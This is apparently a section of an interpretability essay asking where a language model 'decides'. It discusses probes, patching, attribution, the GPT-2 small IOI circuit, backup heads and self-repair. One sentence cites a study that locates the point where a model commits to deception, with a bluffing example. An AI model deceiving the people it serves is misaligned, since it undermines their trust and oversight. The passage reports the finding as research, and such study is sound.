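What a probe finds depends on whether "the answer" means the winning option's position or its letter. In their multiple-choice experiments, Wong and colleagues also reassigned the letters at random and left the options in the same order. Right after the last option, their probes could identify the winning option's position in the middle layers, but not its letter. Just before the answer, they could identify the letter in the late layers, but not the position. So the model settles on the position before it settles on the letter.

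The result also depends on how one reads the activations. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) used the logit lens, which takes the unembedding that the model normally applies after its last layer and applies it to the activations at an earlier one. On 100 four-option commonsense questions, the accuracy of the answers they read from Qwen3-4B jumped from 26% to 87% at layer 25, and the model's final accuracy was 86%. They conclude that the model commits to its answer at that layer. But they read only the last position, and the answer could already be present before layer 25 at another position, or in a form that the logit lens doesn't reveal. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on the same questions jumped to 63% at layer 18 and rose to 80% by the end, so later layers still changed many answers.

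A probe shows that information is present, and patching shows whether the answer depends on it. When patching changes the answer, the effect can reach the logits by two routes. A head's direct effect comes from its own output reaching the unembedding. Its indirect effect comes from changing what later heads do. (Wang and colleagues count a route through MLP layers as direct if it passes through no other head.)

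A common way to estimate direct effects without patching is direct logit attribution. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for an interpretability software library, explains that the final residual stream is the sum of everything the components wrote. The logit difference therefore splits into one term per component:

$$\ell_{\text{Mary}}-\ell_{\text{John}} \approx \sum_{c}\,(w_{\text{Mary}}-w_{\text{John}})\cdot o_c .$$

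Here $o_c$ is what component $c$ wrote at the final position, rescaled by the last normalisation step, and $w_{\text{Mary}}$ and $w_{\text{John}}$ are the unembedding vectors for the two names.

To find when evidence in the prompt stops affecting the answer, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, asked three 32-layer models for the capital of a country. At one layer, they replaced the activations at "Italy" with those at "France" from another prompt. This changed the answer from "Rome" to "Paris" in the lower layers but not in about the top third, presumably because the final position had already received the relevant information from the country's name.

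That point varies with the task. Replacing the activations at all earlier positions with random vectors did not hurt performance on the capitals task in roughly the top 30% of layers. For short sums, tested on a model trained for mathematics, it was harmless only in the top 10%.

Other researchers look for commitment in the text a model writes instead of in its layers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, asked Qwen3-4B questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and had it write several lines before its verdict. After each token, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the two possible verdicts. The model's preference, which was sometimes for the wrong answer, became stable on average 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict, depending on the version of the task.

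A stable preference may still change with new evidence. Zhang and colleagues did not define commitment by altering the numbers partway through. Steering the model's activations shifted the preference but did not reliably change the written answer. *The Point of No Return* (2026) instead locates commitment to a deception at the sentence where the counterfactual rate of deception rises sharply. In one example of bluffing, the model's attention at that sentence shifted towards the sentence just before it.

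A circuit often narrows several candidates to one gradually. In the earlier example of a head with two names, the attention weights were 0.88 and 0.12. If we treat these as probabilities, the uncertainty between the names falls only from 1 bit to about 0.53 bits. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) examines questions with three correct answers, which the model has to list one by one. In the final layers, attention to the last token promotes all three answers, and the one due next gets the highest logit. Several candidates therefore remain until the model outputs a token.

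### A chain of three stages

Suppose a circuit has three stages. Stage A reads one bit from the input and passes it to B, B passes it to C, and C outputs it. If the input is 1, patching a 0 into any one stage always changes the output to 0, so each stage scores 100% and the scores total 300%.

Patching A changes the output only by changing B and C, so adding the effects of all three stages counts the same effect three times. Each measurement is still correct, just as each link in a hanging chain bears the whole load.

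Causal effects can be divided into shares when the parts' contributions add. Suppose three heads add 1, 2 and 1 logits to a lead of 4, and none affects the others. Removing any one head then lowers the lead by exactly what that head added, and the three reductions total 4.

The IOI circuit is partly a chain, because the S-inhibition heads relay a position signal from earlier heads. Patching that signal at its source had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, so the two effects would add up to at least 188% of the S-inhibition heads' effect.

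Direct effects in the three-stage chain do total 100%. If we change A but hold B and C fixed, the output stays the same, so A has no direct effect. The same is true of B. C has the full 100%, but only because it is directly connected to the output. If we add a fourth stage that copies C's bit, that stage has the whole direct effect instead, even though the circuit's output is unchanged.

The other measures give different results for the same chain. Among the three stages, a probe would find the bit first in A. The output is also settled at A, because changing the input after A has read it has no effect. No stage reduces several candidates to one, because the input contains only one bit.

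Suppose a stage outputs 1 only if two signals are both 1. When both are 1, setting either to 0 changes the output, so each scores 100%. When both are 0, setting either to 1 changes nothing, so each scores 0%, although setting both to 1 does change the output. The Shapley value makes the scores total 100% by averaging each signal's effect over the possible orders of changing the signals. Each signal then gets 50% because of the averaging rule, not because it could produce half of the output alone.

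When a circuit combines signals, one place in the circuit can control the answer without containing it. In the earlier exclusive-or example, changing either fact always changes the right answer, but a probe could read the answer only after the circuit had combined the two facts.

### Five meanings in the IOI circuit

Applied to GPT-2 small, the five meanings point to different places, and not all of these placements have equally good evidence:

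| Meaning | Place in the circuit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest readable answer | The second "John" | Inferred from patching and attention patterns |
| Patching changes the answer | S-inhibition heads, among others | Published patching results |
| Largest direct effect | Name movers | Published path patching results |
| New evidence no longer matters | After the S-inhibition heads for which name is repeated, but after the name movers for the names themselves | Inferred from the order of the heads |
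| Several candidates become one | Name movers | Published attention weights, which one has to interpret as narrowing |

The TransformerLens tutorial explains why the second "John" is a natural place to detect the repetition. At the final "to", a head that gives a weight of 0.3 to each "John" has the same output as one that gives 0.6 to a single "John", so a head there can't easily count the mentions. A head at the second "John" only has to check whether the same token has occurred before.

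A probe at the second "John" could probably read where the first "John" was, and so which of the two positions holds the right name. It is less clear whether the probe could read the name "Mary" there. If the answer has to be the name itself, a probe may not be able to read it until much later, perhaps only after the name movers have copied it.

Patching changes the answer most clearly at the S-inhibition heads, but probably not only there. Inverting their position signal alone lowers the logit difference by 4.54. If patching the duplicate token and induction heads lowers it by 88% as much, "John" ends up ahead by about 0.4 logits.

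The layer after which new evidence stops affecting the output depends on which evidence changes. The S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 read from the second "John", so changing the activations at that token after layer 8 should have little effect on the choice. But if the activations at "Mary" were replaced with those for "Anna" just before layer 9, the name movers should still copy "Anna". The position to copy from would then be fixed before the word to output.

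### How the measure determines the answer

Wang and colleagues used path patching in steps, and the heads they found at each step depended on where they measured effects. They found the name movers by measuring effects on the final residual stream, the S-inhibition heads by measuring effects on the name movers' queries, and the duplicate token and induction heads by measuring effects on the S-inhibition heads' values. Someone who stopped after any of these steps could say that the heads found there make the decision.

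In the example of a head with two names, the same result can be credited to two components. Direct logit attribution assigns all of Mary's 3.05-logit lead to that head. But if patching an earlier head's signal reverses the score gap, the lead changes by about 6.1 logits, and one could credit the whole change to the earlier head. Both figures are correct, but the larger one doesn't mean that the earlier head contributes twice as much to the decision.

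A direct contribution may also be unrelated to the choice. The TransformerLens tutorial notes that a bias in GPT-2 small's final normalisation step gives "John" 1 logit more than "Mary" whichever name is correct. Attribution on a single sentence would count this against "Mary". The tutorial avoids the problem by using each pair of names twice, with each name as the correct answer once.

Direct attribution is still useful for finding which components write the answer. For example, the tutorial considers two ways the model might avoid "John": an MLP layer could delete the name after heads have brought both names to the final position, or a head could attend only to "Mary". Large direct contributions from heads that attend to "Mary" would support the second explanation, but they would not show why those heads attend to that name.

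### "Decision-making" heads and "copy" heads

In *How to think step-by-step* (2024), Dutta, Singh and colleagues use "decision-making" and "copying" for parts of a written chain of thought. They gave Llama-2 7B problems about invented creatures. For example, if tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, is Max bright? The model writes out its reasoning before answering. They classify choosing which statement to begin with (here, the one about Max) as decision-making, completing "Max is a" with "lempus" as copying, and concluding that Max is a tumpus as inductive reasoning. They divided each solution into ten such steps.

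To score heads for decision-making, they replaced the output of every head at the final position with an average from other prompts. They then restored one head's original output and measured how much of the right token's probability returned:

$$\mu = \frac{P_{\text{normal}}-P_{\text{all replaced}}}{P_{\text{normal}}-P_{\text{one restored}}} .$$

A head that restores nothing scores 1, and a head that restores half the lost probability scores 2.

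This test comes close to measuring direct effect. The restored head can still act through MLP layers, but it can't change another head's output at that position, because those outputs stay fixed. In the IOI circuit, a name mover would probably score well, since its saved output already points towards "Mary". An S-inhibition head would lose its main route to the answer, since its signal could not change the name movers' outputs. The test could therefore miss heads that can reverse the answer when the rest of the model runs normally.

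Dutta and colleagues scored copying only by the attention weight that a head gives to the token the model has to copy. This score does not measure whether the head writes that token. Their copying score therefore measures what a head selects, while their decision-making score measures what its output does. People usually apply the words "copying" and "decision" to a name mover in almost the opposite way.

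Dutta and colleagues found that many heads were important for all three kinds of step, rather than each kind having its own set. The heads they had chosen for inductive reasoning worked well on every step with the fewest heads active. They conclude that the model's structure does not clearly separate these tasks. "Decision-making" and "copying" are therefore better understood as names for steps in the text than as names for parts of the model.

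They also applied the unembedding to each head's output to find heads that write the answer, which is further evidence about direct effects. All of these heads were in the second half of the model, and several wrote the same answer at once. A non-linear probe could tell from the activations whether two creatures were related, most accurately around layers 10 to 15, but the model needs this information to find the answer, so it isn't the answer itself. Of the five meanings, their tests best support the one based on direct effects. Their attention scores are also relevant to how the model narrows its candidates, but they don't show that a head's choice of token affects the output.

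The later paper *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites Dutta and colleagues for a chain-of-thought reasoning circuit but doesn't separate decisions from copying. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) finds more specialisation in a task where a model reasons in prose and then writes a code. Some heads serve only one kind of decision, such as choosing the code's chapter or one of its characters.

One of these heads helps the model distinguish the right code from a near miss. It gives 33% of its attention to earlier mentions of the near miss, compared with 2% for random heads. Blocking that attention removed all of the head's effect on the decision, while blocking its attention to comparable tokens removed none of it. This is stronger evidence about selection than attention weights alone, because it shows that the head's effect depends on where it attends.

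Wong and colleagues replace the "decide, then copy" account of how models answer multiple-choice questions with one in which the model first selects an option and then binds it to a letter. Their evidence comes from the residual stream, and they leave open whether interventions on individual heads could separate the two stages.

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) says that small models commit early to a choice that no later layer corrects, and that particular attention heads "route the decision to the output". None of the heads that did this repeatedly when the models planned ahead were among the ten most important heads for factual recall.

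The word "route" implies that the decision already exists before these heads act. But six methods that examine the residual stream failed to detect the planning. Only steering succeeded, using features from a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to imitate the model's MLP layers. That success shows that the output depends on the steered features. Showing that the heads only route a decision would also require evidence that their inputs identify the chosen word before the heads match queries with keys.

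## Is it well-posed to ask where the decision is located?

Each of the five meanings of "the decision" can refer to a different part of the same circuit, so there may be no single answer to where a model decides. An experiment on GPT-2 small gives this view some support. Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers at once, the model's main means of writing "Mary", and were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5%.

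### Heads in reserve

Wang and colleagues repeated their path patching on the damaged model and found that other heads had started to write the name. They called the eight with the largest direct effect backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these heads behave much like name movers. Two others attend equally to "Mary" and "John" and copy both, one mostly copies the first "John", and one seems to copy the subject of a clause, which here is the second "John".

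Backup heads make removal a poor test of what a head does. Suppose a main head gives "Mary" its entire lead of 4 logits, and a backup head adds nothing unless the main head is removed, in which case it adds 4. Removing either head alone leaves the lead at 4, so neither seems to matter, but removing both reduces it to zero. If we define the decision's location as the single head whose removal destroys the answer, the decision has no location in this circuit.

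Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a completely inactive backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head under any measure that examines each head separately in the intact model. They therefore measure the effect of removing each head both in the intact model and with the name movers already removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. When one of the eight backups is compared with another head chosen at random, this ranking puts the backup higher about 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

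The backups also respond specifically to the loss of the name movers. Gong and colleagues removed 16 other sets of three heads, which did similar damage, but the ranking then did no better than chance at finding the backups. When they removed the name movers but kept the outputs of the heads their method had picked fixed at their original values, the logit difference dropped sharply.

Even with the backups included, the 26-head circuit is incomplete. Wang and colleagues found that removing random sets of heads, or a whole class such as the name movers, affected the circuit and the full model similarly. They then used a greedy search to find sets that affected the two differently, adding one head at a time to widen the gap. Removing these sets left the circuit and the model apart by as much as 87% of the original logit difference. Most of the sets mixed heads from several classes and had no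 obvious interpretation.

### Self-repair in other models

Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, led GPT-2 small to develop backups. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

McGrath and colleagues gave a language model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport a player is known for, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. When they did this to an attention layer, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which often lower the logit of the model's top token, also lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes together made up for about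 70% of the drop in the logit. They asked whether the layer that produced the answer in the intact model is responsible for it, or the layers that compensate after the damage.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in ordinary text by replacing the output of individual heads. They defined self-repair as the head's lost direct effect minus the resulting drop in the final logit. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it was larger than the original effect, so removing a head improved the prediction.

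Part of this repair, possibly 30%, comes from the final normalisation step rather than from other heads or MLP layers. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream's vector shorter. The normalisation step divides by a number proportional to that length, so it scales up the remaining contributions and the logit partly recovers.

Self-repair may also affect which token a model selects. In the Aunt Sally experiment, Kamath and colleagues could steer fewer than half as many heads once they froze the attention patterns of the rest, and they suspect self-repair is the reason.

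### Replacements or counterweights?

Self-repair makes the decision hardest to locate if a second mechanism takes over the choice. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that usually nothing takes over. In their account, later components already counteract an important component in the intact model, and they counteract it less when its signal weakens.

They tested this on four models that judged whether statements were true, using pairs of statements that differed in one detail. In each model, they found one or two MLP neurons that were especially important for the verdict. They then set these neurons' activations to values between those for the true statement and those for the false one. On their scale $\lambda$, 1 is the neuron's original value, 0 is the midpoint and −1 is its value for the other statement. Within this range, a later component's contribution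 to the verdict was close to a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda .$$

A component with a negative slope $\gamma$ is a counterweight, because it contributes more as the main signal weakens. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues chose these components for promoting or suppressing words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for components in general. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could affect fit the line, and all seven were counterweights.

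The formula also shows how a head could appear inactive. If "own" is 1 and $\gamma$ is −1, the head contributes nothing in the intact model, where $\lambda$ is 1. At $\lambda = 0$, it contributes 1. An experimenter who compared only the intact and damaged models would think the head had switched on, although it had followed the same rule throughout.

Other heads also seem to respond in more than one way when a head is removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed, one by one, ten heads in Pythia-410M that retrieve information from earlier text. Backup heads contributed more, while the heads that normally suppress copying almost stopped doing so. A second test left the retrieval heads in place but blocked their direct input to selected later heads. The suppressing heads still responded but the backup heads did not, so the backups must depend on the retrieval heads by a less direct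 route.

### Heads that work against the answer

Opposition also occurs in undamaged models. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the logit of the name they attend to, which is usually the correct one. Removing one of these heads increases the lead of "Mary", so a ranking of heads by the size of their effect would count it as important, even though it would be odd to say that it helps choose that name.

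*Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) reports that two heads in one layer of Qwen3.6-27B have opposite effects. Each prompt contains a table that assigns letters to four languages, then a passage, and asks for the letter of the passage's language. Mazaheri inserted activations from a prompt with a passage in another language and measured how strongly the model's state then pointed to that language. On a scale from 0 to 1, head 15 in layer 39 moved the state towards the inserted language by 0.019, while head 16 moved it away by 0.042.

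That comparison used only one way of pairing the prompts. In a related task, Mazaheri tested 42 components with four different pairings. Between 15 and 23 components had a statistically significant effect in each pairing, but only 14 did in all four. The effect of head 16 is much larger than most of those that were significant in only some pairings, but it should still be tested with other pairings.

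Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that neighbouring layers partly reverse each other's output in five of seven model families. When they amplified a signal in Llama 3.1 8B, the next layer opposed it more strongly. A probe could therefore find an answer in one layer that the next layer partly removes. But the pattern is absent from GPT-2, so it doesn't explain anything about the IOI circuit.

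### More than one explanation

A claim about where a decision is located usually includes an account of what that part of the network does, and several accounts may fit equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested this in networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error. One circuit could have several valid interpretations, and several algorithms correctly predicted the result of every patch in the test. Even a single algorithm could match different parts of the activations equally well.

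It is unclear how far this carries over to language models, which no one can search exhaustively. But the IOI work contains a milder example. Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backups or the heads that lower the correct name's logit. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was 0.46 lower. On ordinary IOI sentences, the smaller circuit matches the model at least as well as the larger one does. It does worse when experimenters remove random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, because the full model has backups and the smaller circuit doesn't.

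The location can also depend on the choice of measure. Mazaheri measured how visible the passage's language was at different depths in the model. Visibility peaked at layer 26 when measured by the concept's percentile rank among all words in the vocabulary, but at layer 41 under a measure that distinguishes better between ranks near the top.

### Two precedents

Philosophers and neuroscientists have had similar arguments about brains. In *Time and the Observer* (1992), Daniel Dennett and Marcel Kinsbourne rejected the idea that there is a place in the brain where "it all comes together" for consciousness. In one illusion they discuss, two spots of different colours flash one after the other, and people report one moving spot that changes colour on the way. Dennett and Kinsbourne argued that no fact determines whether the brain edits the experience before it becomes conscious or alters the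 memory just afterwards.

Dennett and Kinsbourne accepted that the brain makes individual discriminations at particular places and times, but denied that there had to be a further moment when the result arrives. By their reasoning, we can ask when a head in GPT-2 small detects the repeated "John", but we shouldn't assume that some later event must be *the* decision. Critics such as Ned Block objected that their argument assumes too little about felt experience, but the dispute over attention heads doesn't depend on experience.

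The other precedent is an experiment by Katz and colleagues (2016) in which monkeys judged the direction of motion on a screen. Activity in one brain area, LIP, closely followed the monkeys' choices, but silencing it with a drug had no measurable effect on their accuracy. Silencing another area, MT, greatly reduced accuracy, although its activity was only weakly related to the choices. Silencing LIP did change where the monkeys looked when they were free to choose, which shows that the drug worked there.

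Later studies complicated the result. Zhou and Freedman (2019) found that silencing LIP did impair decisions, especially when the image being judged was in the affected part of the visual field. Jeurissen and colleagues (2022) found that silencing LIP on one side biased choices at first, but the bias faded while the area was still inactive, and they concluded that other areas had compensated. This resembles self-repair, except that the monkeys' brains adjusted over many trials, while a transformer's later layers respond within a single run and without learning.

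### What makes the question answerable

These findings show that "Where is the decision?" can have several answers, which conflict only if the question doesn't specify what the experimenter changed and how the rest of the model could respond. Removing the name movers reduces GPT-2 small's logit difference by 5% when everything else can respond, and by much more when the backups are frozen. The smaller reduction measures how well the model performs without the name movers, while the larger one is closer to what they contribute when the model is intact.

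A claim about location is testable if it states five things:

1. **The variable.** In the IOI task, this could be the position to copy from or the name itself, and the model may settle them at different stages.
2. **The contrast.** A component may matter for "Mary" rather than "John" but not for predicting a name rather than "the". When Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output with an average over other sentences, they removed which name it wrote but kept the fact that it wrote a name.
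3. **The intervention.** Ahmad and colleagues point out that setting a component to zero and setting it to its average remove different amounts of its signal, so researchers who both say they "removed" it may have run different experiments.
4. **What stays fixed.** Later heads, attention patterns and normalisation can each hide or exaggerate an effect if they are free to change.
5. **What would count against the claim.** This includes a comparison with the same change made elsewhere, and a repeat with different prompts as the source of the inserted activations.

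A claim about the model's answer also has to be tested by measuring the answer. In one of Mazaheri's experiments, patching each of three components changed an internal measure of the passage's language by nearly the same amount, but the effects on the answer differed by a factor of 7.4.

Non-uniqueness is less of a problem for claims of this kind. Two researchers may disagree about whether four heads "remove the repeated name" or "mark a position", and both descriptions may fit every test. They can still agree that replacing those heads' output in a specified way reverses the answer.

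### Where the choice passes through a few parts

In some circuits, a small set of components can switch the answer even when no later component is held fixed. The four S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small come close to being such a set, since inverting both of their signals was enough to make the model favour "John" even though the input sentence was unchanged.

The backups did not restore the correct answer in that experiment, probably because it inserted a wrong signal instead of removing a component. If the backups use the same signal to choose a name, a wrong signal makes them choose the wrong name too. A model with a lot of self-repair can therefore still have a narrow point. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, changing the output of a single concordance or discordance head was sometimes enough to switch the answer between "Yes" and "No".

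The neurons that Ahmad and colleagues studied account for only part of the decision. Setting one or two of them to the values they have for the opposite statement removed 53–57% of the model's preference for the correct verdict. On average, the model still preferred that verdict, so a large part of the choice must depend on other paths through the model.

Other choices may be located in a narrow range of layers but not in a small set of components within it. In Mazaheri's language task, replacing the residual stream over the last twelve tokens at layer 42 often changed the answer to the letter for the inserted language. It raised the rate of that answer over other wrong answers by 42.5 percentage points. Replacing the output of every attention and MLP layer from 36 to 42 raised it by only 2.5 points, which could be chance. The evidence therefore supports a claim about depth better than a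 claim about particular components. It doesn't prove that the components are unimportant, because the combined outputs may not have been consistent with one another.

### A vague claim made testable

"GPT-2 small decides between Mary and John in its name movers" could mean almost anything discussed so far. One testable version is:

We can run GPT-2 small on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and, at the final "to", replace the attention patterns of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 with those from the same sentence with Mary as the giver, while keeping every other head's pattern as it was. Over many such pairs of sentences, the model will then prefer the wrong name on average. The same change to three other heads in those layers will not have this effect.

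Here the variable is the position that the name movers copy from, and the contrast is between the two names. The claim is false if the model still prefers "Mary", or if changing other heads shifts its preference just as well.

Letting the other attention patterns change would test a different claim. The S-inhibition heads would still steer the backups away from "John", so the backups might attend more to "Mary" and restore the answer. The name movers might then pass the test only when the other patterns are frozen. That would mean their attention patterns are enough to switch the answer when nothing else adjusts, but are not a narrow point in the model as it normally runs.
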